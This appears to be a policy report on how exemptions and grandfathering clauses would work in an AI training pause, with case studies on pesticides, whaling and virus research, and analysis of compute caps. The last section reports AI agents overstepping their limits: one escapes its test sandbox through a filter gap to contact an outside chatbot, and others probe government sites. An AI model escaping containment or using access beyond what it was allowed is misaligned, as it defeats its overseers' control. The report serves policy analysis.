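When officials grant exemptions case by case, developers gain little by rushing to start before a cut-off date. They have to persuade an official instead, who can refuse or allow less the next year. Some such exemptions have shrunk almost to nothing, while others grew for decades. One exemption let Americans use the pesticide methyl bromide, and the amount allowed fell by 94 per cent between 2005 and 2013. Japan issued its own permits to hunt whales for research, and its whalers killed more than four times as many whales under them in 2005 as in 1987. When the US government stopped funding risky virus experiments in 2014, it let a third of the projects resume within two months.

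### A pesticide that farmers had to give up

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting tomatoes or strawberries. The gas destroys ozone, so the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase it out. The United States had to cut production and imports in steps from their 1991 level and end them in 2005, apart from exemptions the treaty's members accepted, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

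The main exemption was for "critical" uses. A use qualified only if losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market and the user had no feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Each year, growers applied to the EPA, and the US government reviewed their applications and asked the treaty's other members for a total quantity, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. A technical panel examined each country's request before the members decided, according to *Decision XVI/2* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Each country had to supply enough information to justify its request, according to a draft handbook UNEP published in 2005. A full round took up to three years and produced permission for one year of use.

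The United States first asked for an exemption equal to 39 per cent of the 1991 level for 2005, and got 37 per cent. Yet it had already cut its use to 30 per cent by 2002, according to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides. In the first year of a supposedly complete phase-out, Americans could therefore use more than they had used three years earlier. PANNA blames the administration of George W. Bush, which pressed for exemptions mainly on behalf of tomato growers and other farmers who treated soil before planting. Growers could draw on old stocks for part of the allowance, so new production need not have risen as much. Even so, UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists 6,898 tonnes of production and imports for the United States in 2006, nearly 60 per cent of the total for all the countries it covers.

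After that the exemption shrank every year. The table gives American requests and approvals as percentages of the 1991 level.

| Year | Requested | Approved | Share of request approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 95% |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 86% |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 86% |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 88% |

The last American critical uses of methyl bromide were for 2016, under EPA's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*. A few countries took longer. Australia and South Africa were still filing reports on alternatives in 2022, according to UNEP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Use*.

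From 2005 to 2013, the other members approved about 91 per cent of the total amount the United States requested. The requests themselves fell by 94 per cent, so the exemption would have shrunk by that much even if the members had approved everything. EPA's *2007 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the decline largely to alternatives coming on the market. The 2007 request covered 15 crops or uses, and so did the 2009 request, according to EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, although the quantity had fallen by a third. Growers seem to have used less on each crop well before they gave up the pesticide altogether.

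Approvals for those nine years add up to about 160 per cent of the 1991 level, so the exemption let Americans use about 19 months' worth of the old supply. If approvals had stayed at 37 per cent, they would have used 40 months' worth. The yearly reductions therefore cut the total by about half, but they came slowly. Approvals for 2006 were only 14 per cent below those for 2005. If the exemption from a two-year AI pause shrank at this rate, the pause would end before the shrinking made much difference, and a three-year approval round would outlast the pause.

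Some users never had to go through the yearly review. The treaty separately exempts quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which is fumigation that stops pests from crossing borders in traded goods. EPA's *Air programs* lists this exemption alongside critical uses. The treaty sets no yearly limit on it, and the members don't vote on each country's quantity. Worldwide use under this exemption has stayed fairly level while critical uses dwindled, and it now makes up most of the remaining use. An AI law could have the same problem if a panel examined every commercial project but a whole category, such as defence, needed no approval.

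### Whalers who wrote their own permits

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. A member government that objected in time did not have to obey the decision. Any member government could also issue permits for its own whalers to kill as many whales as it chose for scientific research. The whaling convention requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they had meat they could sell.

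Japan first objected to the whaling moratorium, and its whalers killed 5,519 whales in the 1985–86 season, according to Statista. The United States then threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew the objection. In the 1987–88 season the fleet returned to the Antarctic with research permits and killed 273 minke whales in what the International Whaling Commission calls a "feasibility study".

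The Antarctic catch under permit reached 440 in the 1995–96 season and 866 in 2005–06. Japan also began a research hunt in the North Pacific in 1994, taking 21 whales that year and 377 in 2005. The programmes had added sei, Bryde's, sperm and fin whales by then. The table, calculated from the Commission's catch list, shows the number of whales killed under three kinds of exemption. It counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

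| Year | Japan, research permits | Norway, objection | Indigenous subsistence hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 | 373 | 291 |
| 1993 | 330 | 157 | 184 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | 639 | 389 |
| 2014 | 196 | 736 | 355 |
| 2018 | 640 | 454 | 307 |
| 2022 | 0 (270 killed commercially) | 581 | 365 |

In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled on Australia's case against Japan over Antarctic whaling. The judges accepted that the programme involved some science. But they found that its design was not reasonable for its stated aims, partly because Japan had not seriously examined whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods. They ordered Japan, which had been issuing Antarctic permits for 27 years, to revoke the existing ones.

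The Antarctic fleet killed no whales in the 2014–15 season. The judges had ruled against only one research programme, however, so Japan was free to design another. Under the new programme it caught 333 to 335 whales a year for four seasons, far fewer than at the 2005 peak but more than the 251 and 103 it had caught in the two seasons before the ruling.

Japan left the Commission in 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling nearer home. Outside the moratorium, it no longer needed to label its whaling as research, and its total catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022. This is some evidence that the permits had encouraged hunting that paid poorly, because a country that wanted to keep its Antarctic fleet had to send it out to do research.

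Norway never withdrew its objections from 1982 and 1985, according to an annual report of the International Whaling Commission. It largely stopped commercial whaling after 1987 but resumed in 1993, catching 157 minke whales under objection that year and 736 in 2014. No outside body limits this hunt. The catch has since fallen below Norway's own quota, and Statista describes the industry as stagnating despite government support, so weak demand has probably limited the catch more than the Commission has. Iceland rejoined the Commission with a reservation against the moratorium, which works much like an objection, and killed 148 fin whales in 2022.

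The moratorium still helped whales despite these exemptions. The largest Antarctic research catch was less than a fifth of the 4,969 minke whales that Japan and the Soviet Union killed there commercially, under objection, in 1985–86. Nobody has reported catching a blue whale since. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which campaigns to end whaling, credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. But EIA (2024) calculates that by August 2024 Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed more than 44,000 whales despite the moratorium. No single whaling ship could wipe out a species, but one exempt training run could produce the model that supporters of an AI pause fear, so a similar result might not satisfy them.

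The last column of the table shows what happened when the Commission kept control of an exemption. The Commission sets limits for hunts by indigenous communities in Greenland, Alaska, Russia and the Caribbean. These hunters killed 357 whales in 1986 and 365 in 2022. The catch varied in between, mostly because Russian hunters took none in some years, but it never rose sharply as Japan's research catch did. It didn't shrink either, and the Commission hadn't meant it to, since these communities eat the whales and have hunted them for generations.

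### The first pause on virus experiments

The 2014 pause on gain-of-function virus research is the closest of these cases to an AI pause, because officials stopped research that was already under way and feared a single catastrophic accident. These experiments give a virus new abilities, often so scientists can learn which mutations would make it more dangerous to people. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding some of this work on 17 October 2014.

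The pause in U.S. Government (2014) covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", with no limit on the number of exemptions. Officials expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three.

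The government had announced that it would withhold only new money and ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent some of them orders to stop. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told a federal advisory committee that her order covered even projects tracking flu viruses already in circulation, according to KCUR (2014). Under the announcement, the pause would not normally cover naturally occurring viruses. An official replied, one week into the pause, that the government could grant waivers.

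KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that the NIH had granted seven exceptions by 18 December, five for MERS experiments in mice and two for flu studies. The MERS researchers wanted to make the virus better at infecting mice so they could test vaccines and drugs. They argued that this would probably not make it worse for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments, agreed and thought it reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work.

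The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH eventually exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Seven of the ten exemptions came in the first two months, so the number grew quickly and then almost stopped growing. That looks more like officials correcting a rule they had drawn too broadly than like steady erosion. But exemptions were the wrong way to correct it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* stresses that research had to be "urgently" necessary to qualify. The researchers mostly argued in public that their work was safe, which is a reason to leave it out of the rule altogether.

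Officials could also let work continue by deciding that the pause did not cover it. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained emails in which a member of an NIH committee that reviewed proposals commented that an experiment with SARS should be OK "if this is just one gene" (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). A count of exceptions leaves out decisions like these. An AI regulator would make many of them, for instance whenever a company asked whether a planned experiment counted as a training run.

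### What replaced the pause

The NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). A committee of the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals to enhance potential pandemic viruses before the department funded them. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, called this review "just a way of regularizing the process" that had produced the exceptions.

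The department reviewed only four projects under the new policy, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, its office for emergency preparedness. Two were flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped. The committee approved both with changes, and they received funding in 2019. It rejected the risky parts of the other two, which it received in 2019 and 2024. A refusal rate of one half is much higher than any the United States faced over methyl bromide. However, the committee reviewed only projects referred by the agencies that wanted to fund them, so four reviews could mean that little dangerous work was going on or that agencies rarely referred it.

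Applicants had to meet eight criteria, including that no feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who wanted tighter controls, criticizes this criterion in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He gives the example of a researcher who asks whether a particular strain of flu could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Only the dangerous experiment can answer that question for certain, so the researcher always meets the criterion, even if the answer isn't very useful. Inglesby also objected that the policy exempted surveillance from review, since calling work surveillance doesn't make a new virus any safer.

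President Donald Trump signed an order on 5 May 2025 to restrict such research further (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). It suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* complained. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

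The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is stricter than its predecessors in most ways. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous work, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, where this could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such results needs a review by a single independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The funding agency still makes the decision, but the body advises it, normally within 90 days, and must publish a report on its recommendations every year. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work did not need review, which would catch some of the decisions that escaped notice after 2014.

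The exception for emergencies and national security is narrower too. In 2014 an agency head could grant it. Under the 2026 policy, agency heads who think the benefits exceed the risks can only request a faster review, completed within 30 days. But the government set no limit on how many projects the body may approve. Applicants can also argue that the ban doesn't cover their research, because it applies only to work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

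Researchers were still waiting for the new system months after the policy came out. Officials had 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until November, to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both are in place. ASPR says that a federally funded research centre will run the body and promises further details "at a later date". The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen had also stopped.

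A long suspension therefore has a drawback that the quick exceptions of 2014 avoided. Microbiologists object to the policy itself, and their professional society said it would hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded work, so scientists doing that work hardly need an exemption. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies, so a pause that worked only through federal grants would barely affect them.

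### Who decides, and what the applicant can do without

The table sets out the terms of each exemption next to its results.

| Exemption | Who decides | Test | How long | Outside limit on the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Treaty members, after expert review | Market disruption and no feasible alternative | 1 year | Yes | US approvals fell from 37% to 2.2% in 8 years |
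| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each country | Purpose of the treatment | No end date | No | Fairly level |
| Whaling for research | The whaling country | Scientific purpose | The country chooses | No | 273 whales in 1987, 1,243 in 2005 |
| Whaling under objection | The whaling country | None | No end date | No | Norway's catch rose from 157 to 736, then fell to 581 |
| Subsistence whaling | Whaling Commission | Needs of indigenous communities | Several years | Yes | 357 whales in 1986, 365 in 2022 |
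| Virus research, 2014 | Head of the funding agency | Urgent need | None stated | No | 7 of 21 projects in two months, 10 in three years |

Critical uses of methyl bromide were subject to outside review, but refusals account for very little of their decline. Americans who wanted the chemical had to persuade foreign governments whose own farmers were giving it up, and those governments approved nine-tenths of what the Americans asked for. The other exemptions had no such review. Japan never had to convince anyone that it needed to kill 866 whales, the NIH decided whether to exempt research that it was itself funding, and starting in 2025 the Trump administration decided by itself which polluting facilities to exempt.

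Perhaps exemptions for methyl bromide shrank only because growers found other ways to kill pests, in which case any exemption would have shrunk. The EPA's own explanation supports this. If it is right, the precedent is discouraging for an AI pause, because a company that wants the most capable model in the world can't buy a substitute for it.

Substitutes can't be the whole explanation. They were already good enough in 2002 for Americans to have cut their use of the pesticide to 30 per cent of the 1991 level, yet three years later the government won permission for 37 per cent. Whale researchers could also count whales from ships and take small skin samples from living animals, but Japan's research catch still quadrupled. Applicants have little reason to switch to a substitute when nobody with the power to refuse asks about it. Under the yearly review, the Americans had to explain each year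 why growers still needed the pesticide. Under UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*, the technical panel also had to report how much each country had requested, how much the members had approved, and how much the country had licensed or used. A country that asked for more than its farmers needed would have found the excess awkward to explain the following year.

Subsistence whaling helps separate the two causes. The Commission reviews those hunts and limits the total catch, but it doesn't expect the hunters to find a substitute, and the catch has stayed level. So an outside decision-maker with a fixed total can probably keep an exemption from growing, but shrinking it also requires substitutes. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. Growers may have dropped methyl bromide partly because it became scarce and expensive, and whaling matters to Japan and Norway for national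 pride as well as money.

Some applicants for an AI exemption would have substitutes. A hospital group that wants to search medical records can probably use a model already on sale or train a small one below the compute threshold, so a reviewer could refuse it a frontier training run. Other applicants would describe their aim so narrowly that nothing else would do. A company that says it must study how its own next model behaves can truthfully add, as Lipsitch's flu researcher can, that no substitute would answer its question. Finke expects AI developers to work hard at satisfying any condition that would relax a treaty's limits, whatever its purpose. A reviewer would therefore have to ask whether anyone outside the company needs the answer, which is harder to judge than whether a tomato grower has another way to kill worms.

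## Can a law say which AI projects already exist?

To exempt existing projects, lawmakers have to distinguish them from new ones. American utilities and regulators argued for thirty years about when a rebuilt boiler became a new one. The distinction will be harder to make for AI models, because developers update them continually and can build many new models from one old one. A law can make a workable distinction by limiting how much computing a developer adds after a fixed date. But the limit has to cover all of the developer's training runs combined, and it will restrict developers less as training methods improve.

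### Where one model ends and the next begins

A developer can copy a model's files in minutes, train the copy further, and sell the result under the old name or a new one, while keeping the original unchanged. A boiler, by contrast, stays where its owner built it, and an inspector can compare it with the original drawings.

Model names don't reliably show whether a release is a new model or an earlier one with more training. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. GPT-6.2 could be GPT-6.1 with more post-training, or it could come from a different pretraining run. If a law had exempted only models that existed on 1 October, that difference might have decided whether OpenAI could sell GPT-6.2.

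Outsiders can only guess how such models are related. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), suspects that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 after further pretraining. He also thinks Claude Opus 5.0 may be an earlier saved copy from the run that later produced Opus 5.5. He is working from published charts and prices and could easily be wrong. A regulator with access to Anthropic's training logs would know how the models are related, but would still need a rule for whether two saved copies from one run count as one model or two.

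A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without copying any of its parameters. In distillation, an old model writes answers and a new one learns to imitate them. The new model starts from random parameters, so it is formally new, but much of its ability comes from the old one.

Some models exist for months before anyone outside the company hears of them. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress that included three unreleased ones, from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. An exemption for models "in existence" would have let Anthropic keep all three, while one for models "on the market" would not have covered them. Lawmakers who voted for the broader exemption in November wouldn't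 have known about these models.

### A run that is two-fifths complete

Suppose a moratorium takes effect when a developer's training run has completed 4 × 10^25 of a planned 10^26 operations. On the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples, the run has taken about twelve days and needs about seventeen more. The developer has saved a copy of the partly trained model. Lawmakers have at least four ways to treat this case.

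They could stop the run but let the developer keep and use the saved copy. The copy would be worse than a finished model trained with the same 4 × 10^25 operations. Engineers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably, and this copy has missed both that stage and post-training. The developer would therefore ask for a little more computing to make it useful.

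If lawmakers let the run finish instead, the law has to define "finish". A developer that had told nobody its plans could claim it had always meant to reach 10^27, which would take another nine months. Even if the developer's plan is honest, someone has to decide whether finishing includes post-training. Lawmakers would also need to be careful with a general grace period, since thirty days to wind down operations would be more than enough to complete this run.

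A freeze would bar the developer from training or using the saved copy until the pause ended. An inspector could record the copy's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. A matching hash after the pause would show that the developer was resuming from the same copy. It wouldn't rule out that the developer had trained a duplicate in the meantime, so inspectors would also have to monitor the chips.

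Lawmakers could also cap the remaining computing. If the cap were 5 × 10^24 operations, for example, the developer would reach it in about 35 hours on the same chips. The developer could make the final small adjustments and do some post-training, but could not complete the original plan.

| Rule | Operations still allowed | Total if used | What the developer can use during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
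| Stop the run | 0 | 4 × 10^25 | The unfinished copy |
| Let it finish | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | The full model |
| Freeze the copy | 0 | 4 × 10^25 | Nothing from this run |
| Cap the rest at 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^25 | A usable but smaller model |

Someone who fears what the developer's own staff might do with a stronger model should prefer the freeze, because stopping the run leaves the staff with a copy that may already be useful for research. The cap wastes less, and a developer might accept it more readily. But it depends on an accurate count of every operation from the first day of the pause, and developers would have good reasons to dispute that count.

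### How a draft treaty treats older models

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a cap on further training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stop large-scale training. The agreement has three limits.

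| Limit (FLOP) | What it does | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Bans any larger training run | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | Bans any larger post-training run | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 | Requires approval for any larger run | 4 minutes |

The draft largely avoids deciding how old a project is. It counts any training on an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training, even if the developer calls it something else. An old model can stay in use, but nobody may train it further with more than 10^23 operations in a single run. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of their developers had published the parameters, so no government could stop people from using those models. Governments could still prevent large modifications, since those need a lot of chips.

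The half-finished run would have to stop under this draft, however a lawyer described it. If the saved copy is an AI created before the agreement, the remaining 6 × 10^25 operations count as post-training and are 600 times the cap. If the copy is too incomplete to count as an AI, the run is still pretraining and has already used 40 times the pretraining limit. The description affects only what the developer may do next. If the copy counts as an old AI, it may receive 10^23 more operations, which is probably too little to make it useful.

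A country that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and report it to the coalition's technical body, and the run may resume only if that body approves. The same body could authorise exceptions, including for medical technology and safety testing.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computing before it began. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing, on site. The advance estimate deals with developers that later change their story about how large a run was meant to be. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer could also make a run look smaller by counting less precise operations as fractions of a full one. To prevent this, the draft would have inspectors count either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision,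 whichever was higher.

### Why the law has to add runs together

A developer limited to 10^23 operations per run could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22, each starting from the model the previous run produced. The total would be 9 × 10^23, nine times the cap. On 100,000 chips this would take a little over six hours, plus the wait for approvals.

The draft's definitions and its article on training limits do not count successive runs on the same model together. Article IV bans "any post-training run exceeding" the cap, so on a literal reading all ten runs are legal. Inspectors could still prevent them, because every run of 9 × 10^22 needs their approval and they could refuse the second or third. They could also argue that ten linked runs are really one, because the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, but the plainer reading favours the developer.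 The head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk.

Runs below 10^22 operations are a bigger problem, because the draft requires no approval for them. A developer could do a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 operations and reach the same total of 9 × 10^23 without approval. This would take nearly two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that an owner could keep outside a monitored building, but in a large data centre it would again take hours. Inspectors there would see the chips working, but the agreement would allow each run.

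Lawmakers could close the gap by limiting the sum. For any model, inspectors would add up the training that had gone into it, and into every earlier version it came from, since the law took effect:

training on this version + training on all its earlier versions since the start date ≤ cap.

Under a cap of 10^23 operations, a developer could legally make one update of 6 × 10^22 operations but not add a second of the same size on top of it, because the total would be 1.2 × 10^23. The developer could, however, legally make twenty such updates that each start from the original model, using 1.2 × 10^24 operations in total, and keep the best. A stricter law would make all the versions share one allowance. That could work for a model held by a single company but not for one whose parameters are public, because thousands of strangers may be adapting it without knowing about one another.

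Distillation, which trains a new model on an old model's answers, would get round either version because the two models share no parameters. Under the draft agreement, the new model would get the limit for new models, 10^24, which is ten times the old model's limit. The computation used to write the answers would not count, because writing answers doesn't change any parameters. To include it, a law would have to list it separately.

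### Article 111 and the one-third test

The European Union's AI Act contains working examples of several of these rules, although it regulates AI rather than pausing it. Article 111 covers systems that existed before the Act applied. It gives older general-purpose models their two extra years to comply, but it is more lenient towards "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. High-risk systems that were on sale or in use before the rules for them begin to apply are exempt from those rules unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but the others have no deadline.

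A private company's old hiring software could therefore stay exempt as long as nobody changed its design significantly. The owner of an old American coal plant was in much the same position, and the meaning of "significant" is as open to dispute as that of "routine". Software is also easier to leave unchanged than a boiler, because it doesn't wear out, so an owner could keep the exemption by putting off improvements.

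The original cut-off for these systems was 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices, and the cut-off moved with them. Under the old timetable, a hiring system that goes on sale in mid-2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it can stay exempt until its design changes. Supporters of the delay wanted to give companies more time because the technical standards were not ready, but the delay may also give sixteen months' worth of additional hiring systems an exemption with no end date. A moratorium that tied its cut-off to its starting date would have the same weakness, because every postponement would exempt more projects.

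The Act counts computing better than the draft treaty does. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once the cumulative computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations, so a developer can't avoid the presumption by splitting the training into several runs. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. That would cover the half-finished run, whose planned total is ten times the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that "cumulative compute" covers newer ways of improving models, such as letting them reason longer before answering. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do broaden the term somewhat, by counting the computing that a developer uses to generate training text.

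Under those guidelines, the Commission will also generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if it adapts another developer's model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. The test determines who has to write the documentation, and for that purpose it sensibly spares small firms that make small changes.

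It would allow far too much as a modification rule for a moratorium. Someone who took over the half-finished model at 4 × 10^25 operations could add 1.3 × 10^25 more, over a hundred times what the draft treaty permits. A percentage limit also allows the largest additions to the largest models, which are a moratorium's main target. If the baseline rose after each change, eight successive additions of one-third would multiply the total about tenfold, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 10.

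The one-third test applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model. When the original developer continues training its own, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines. This simplifies paperwork, because the developer keeps one set of documents up to date. But a moratorium that used the same rule would let OpenAI or Anthropic train an exempt model indefinitely, while stopping a small company from doing the same.

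### What a compute limit misses

All of these rules treat the amount of computing as a measure of how capable a model will be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that make this measure look less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they were released. Outside estimates of the computing used had usually been too high.

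backslashN notes that the 10^26 figure includes post-training, so a law with that threshold would have missed most of these models even if it added all the runs together. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also argued that a rule based on 10^26 alone can overlook capable models, and that it had left July's Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently. That makes the advice more credible, although a company that leads in efficiency also has reasons to publicise its lead.

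The exceptions implied by "most" may be the models that matter most. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest, used about 3 × 10^26 operations. He adds that if methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If he is right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover the most capable models, but only for a short time.

A little arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed threshold loosens. If training methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years

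what the threshold allows, measured in today's operations = threshold × g^t.

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 operations would, after about two years and one month, allow a model as good as one that takes 10^26 today. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, this would take a little over four years. The half-finished run has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its developer switched to methods twice as efficient for the remaining 6 × 10^25 operations, those operations would achieve as much as 1.2 × 10^26 with the original methods.

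Much of this progress comes from better training text, which a law about algorithms might not touch. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, nearly doubling each year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split may be different for frontier models. But a developer could add better text to an exempt run without changing its code.

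In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses the fact that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. A threshold far below the frontier would therefore keep developers from getting the full benefit of some discoveries. The draft treaty also limits new methods more directly, by restricting research into them and allowing runs above 10^22 operations to use only techniques on an approved list.

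A law could instead use a measurement of the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross each limit until they can monitor and understand their models better. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, and more capable models have lower losses. It is calculated as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.1.

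A loss limit wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a project was old or new. Inspectors could test each saved copy from a run and stop the run when the loss reached the limit, no matter when it began or how efficient its methods were. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback here is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A developer could improve an exempt model by a similar amount without changing its pretraining loss.

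Any limit on single models or runs also leaves most of a company's computing unrestricted. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier examples costs about $210 million, or about 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. The company could spend the rest on research that stays far below the threshold.

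In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of each company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its chips for this and 19 per cent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Under such a cap, the developer could finish its half-finished training run, but the run would count towards the same 15 per cent as its other work on making models more capable. Inspectors would have to classify how computing is used instead of when projects began. Some computing would be hard to classify because it both serves customers and improves models, since companies train on part of what their models write for customers.

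### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work voluntarily in 2026, which gives some idea of how developers define a pause when they can choose the terms. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in its network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff began responding about three minutes later. Five days after the incident, OpenAI announced a training pause that also covered evaluation of its newest models and their use of software tools. ChatGPT and paid access to OpenAI's other released models continued as normal, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

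OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face breach (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The run on 100,000 chips was two-fifths complete and needed more than eleven days to finish.

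OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the agent had escaped. That run had already penalised such escapes, and the company planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. A simple grandfathering clause would have allowed OpenAI to continue the old run, because it already existed, but not to start the replacement. A developer in that position would have a strong reason to patch the old run and resume it without knowing whether the patch would work.

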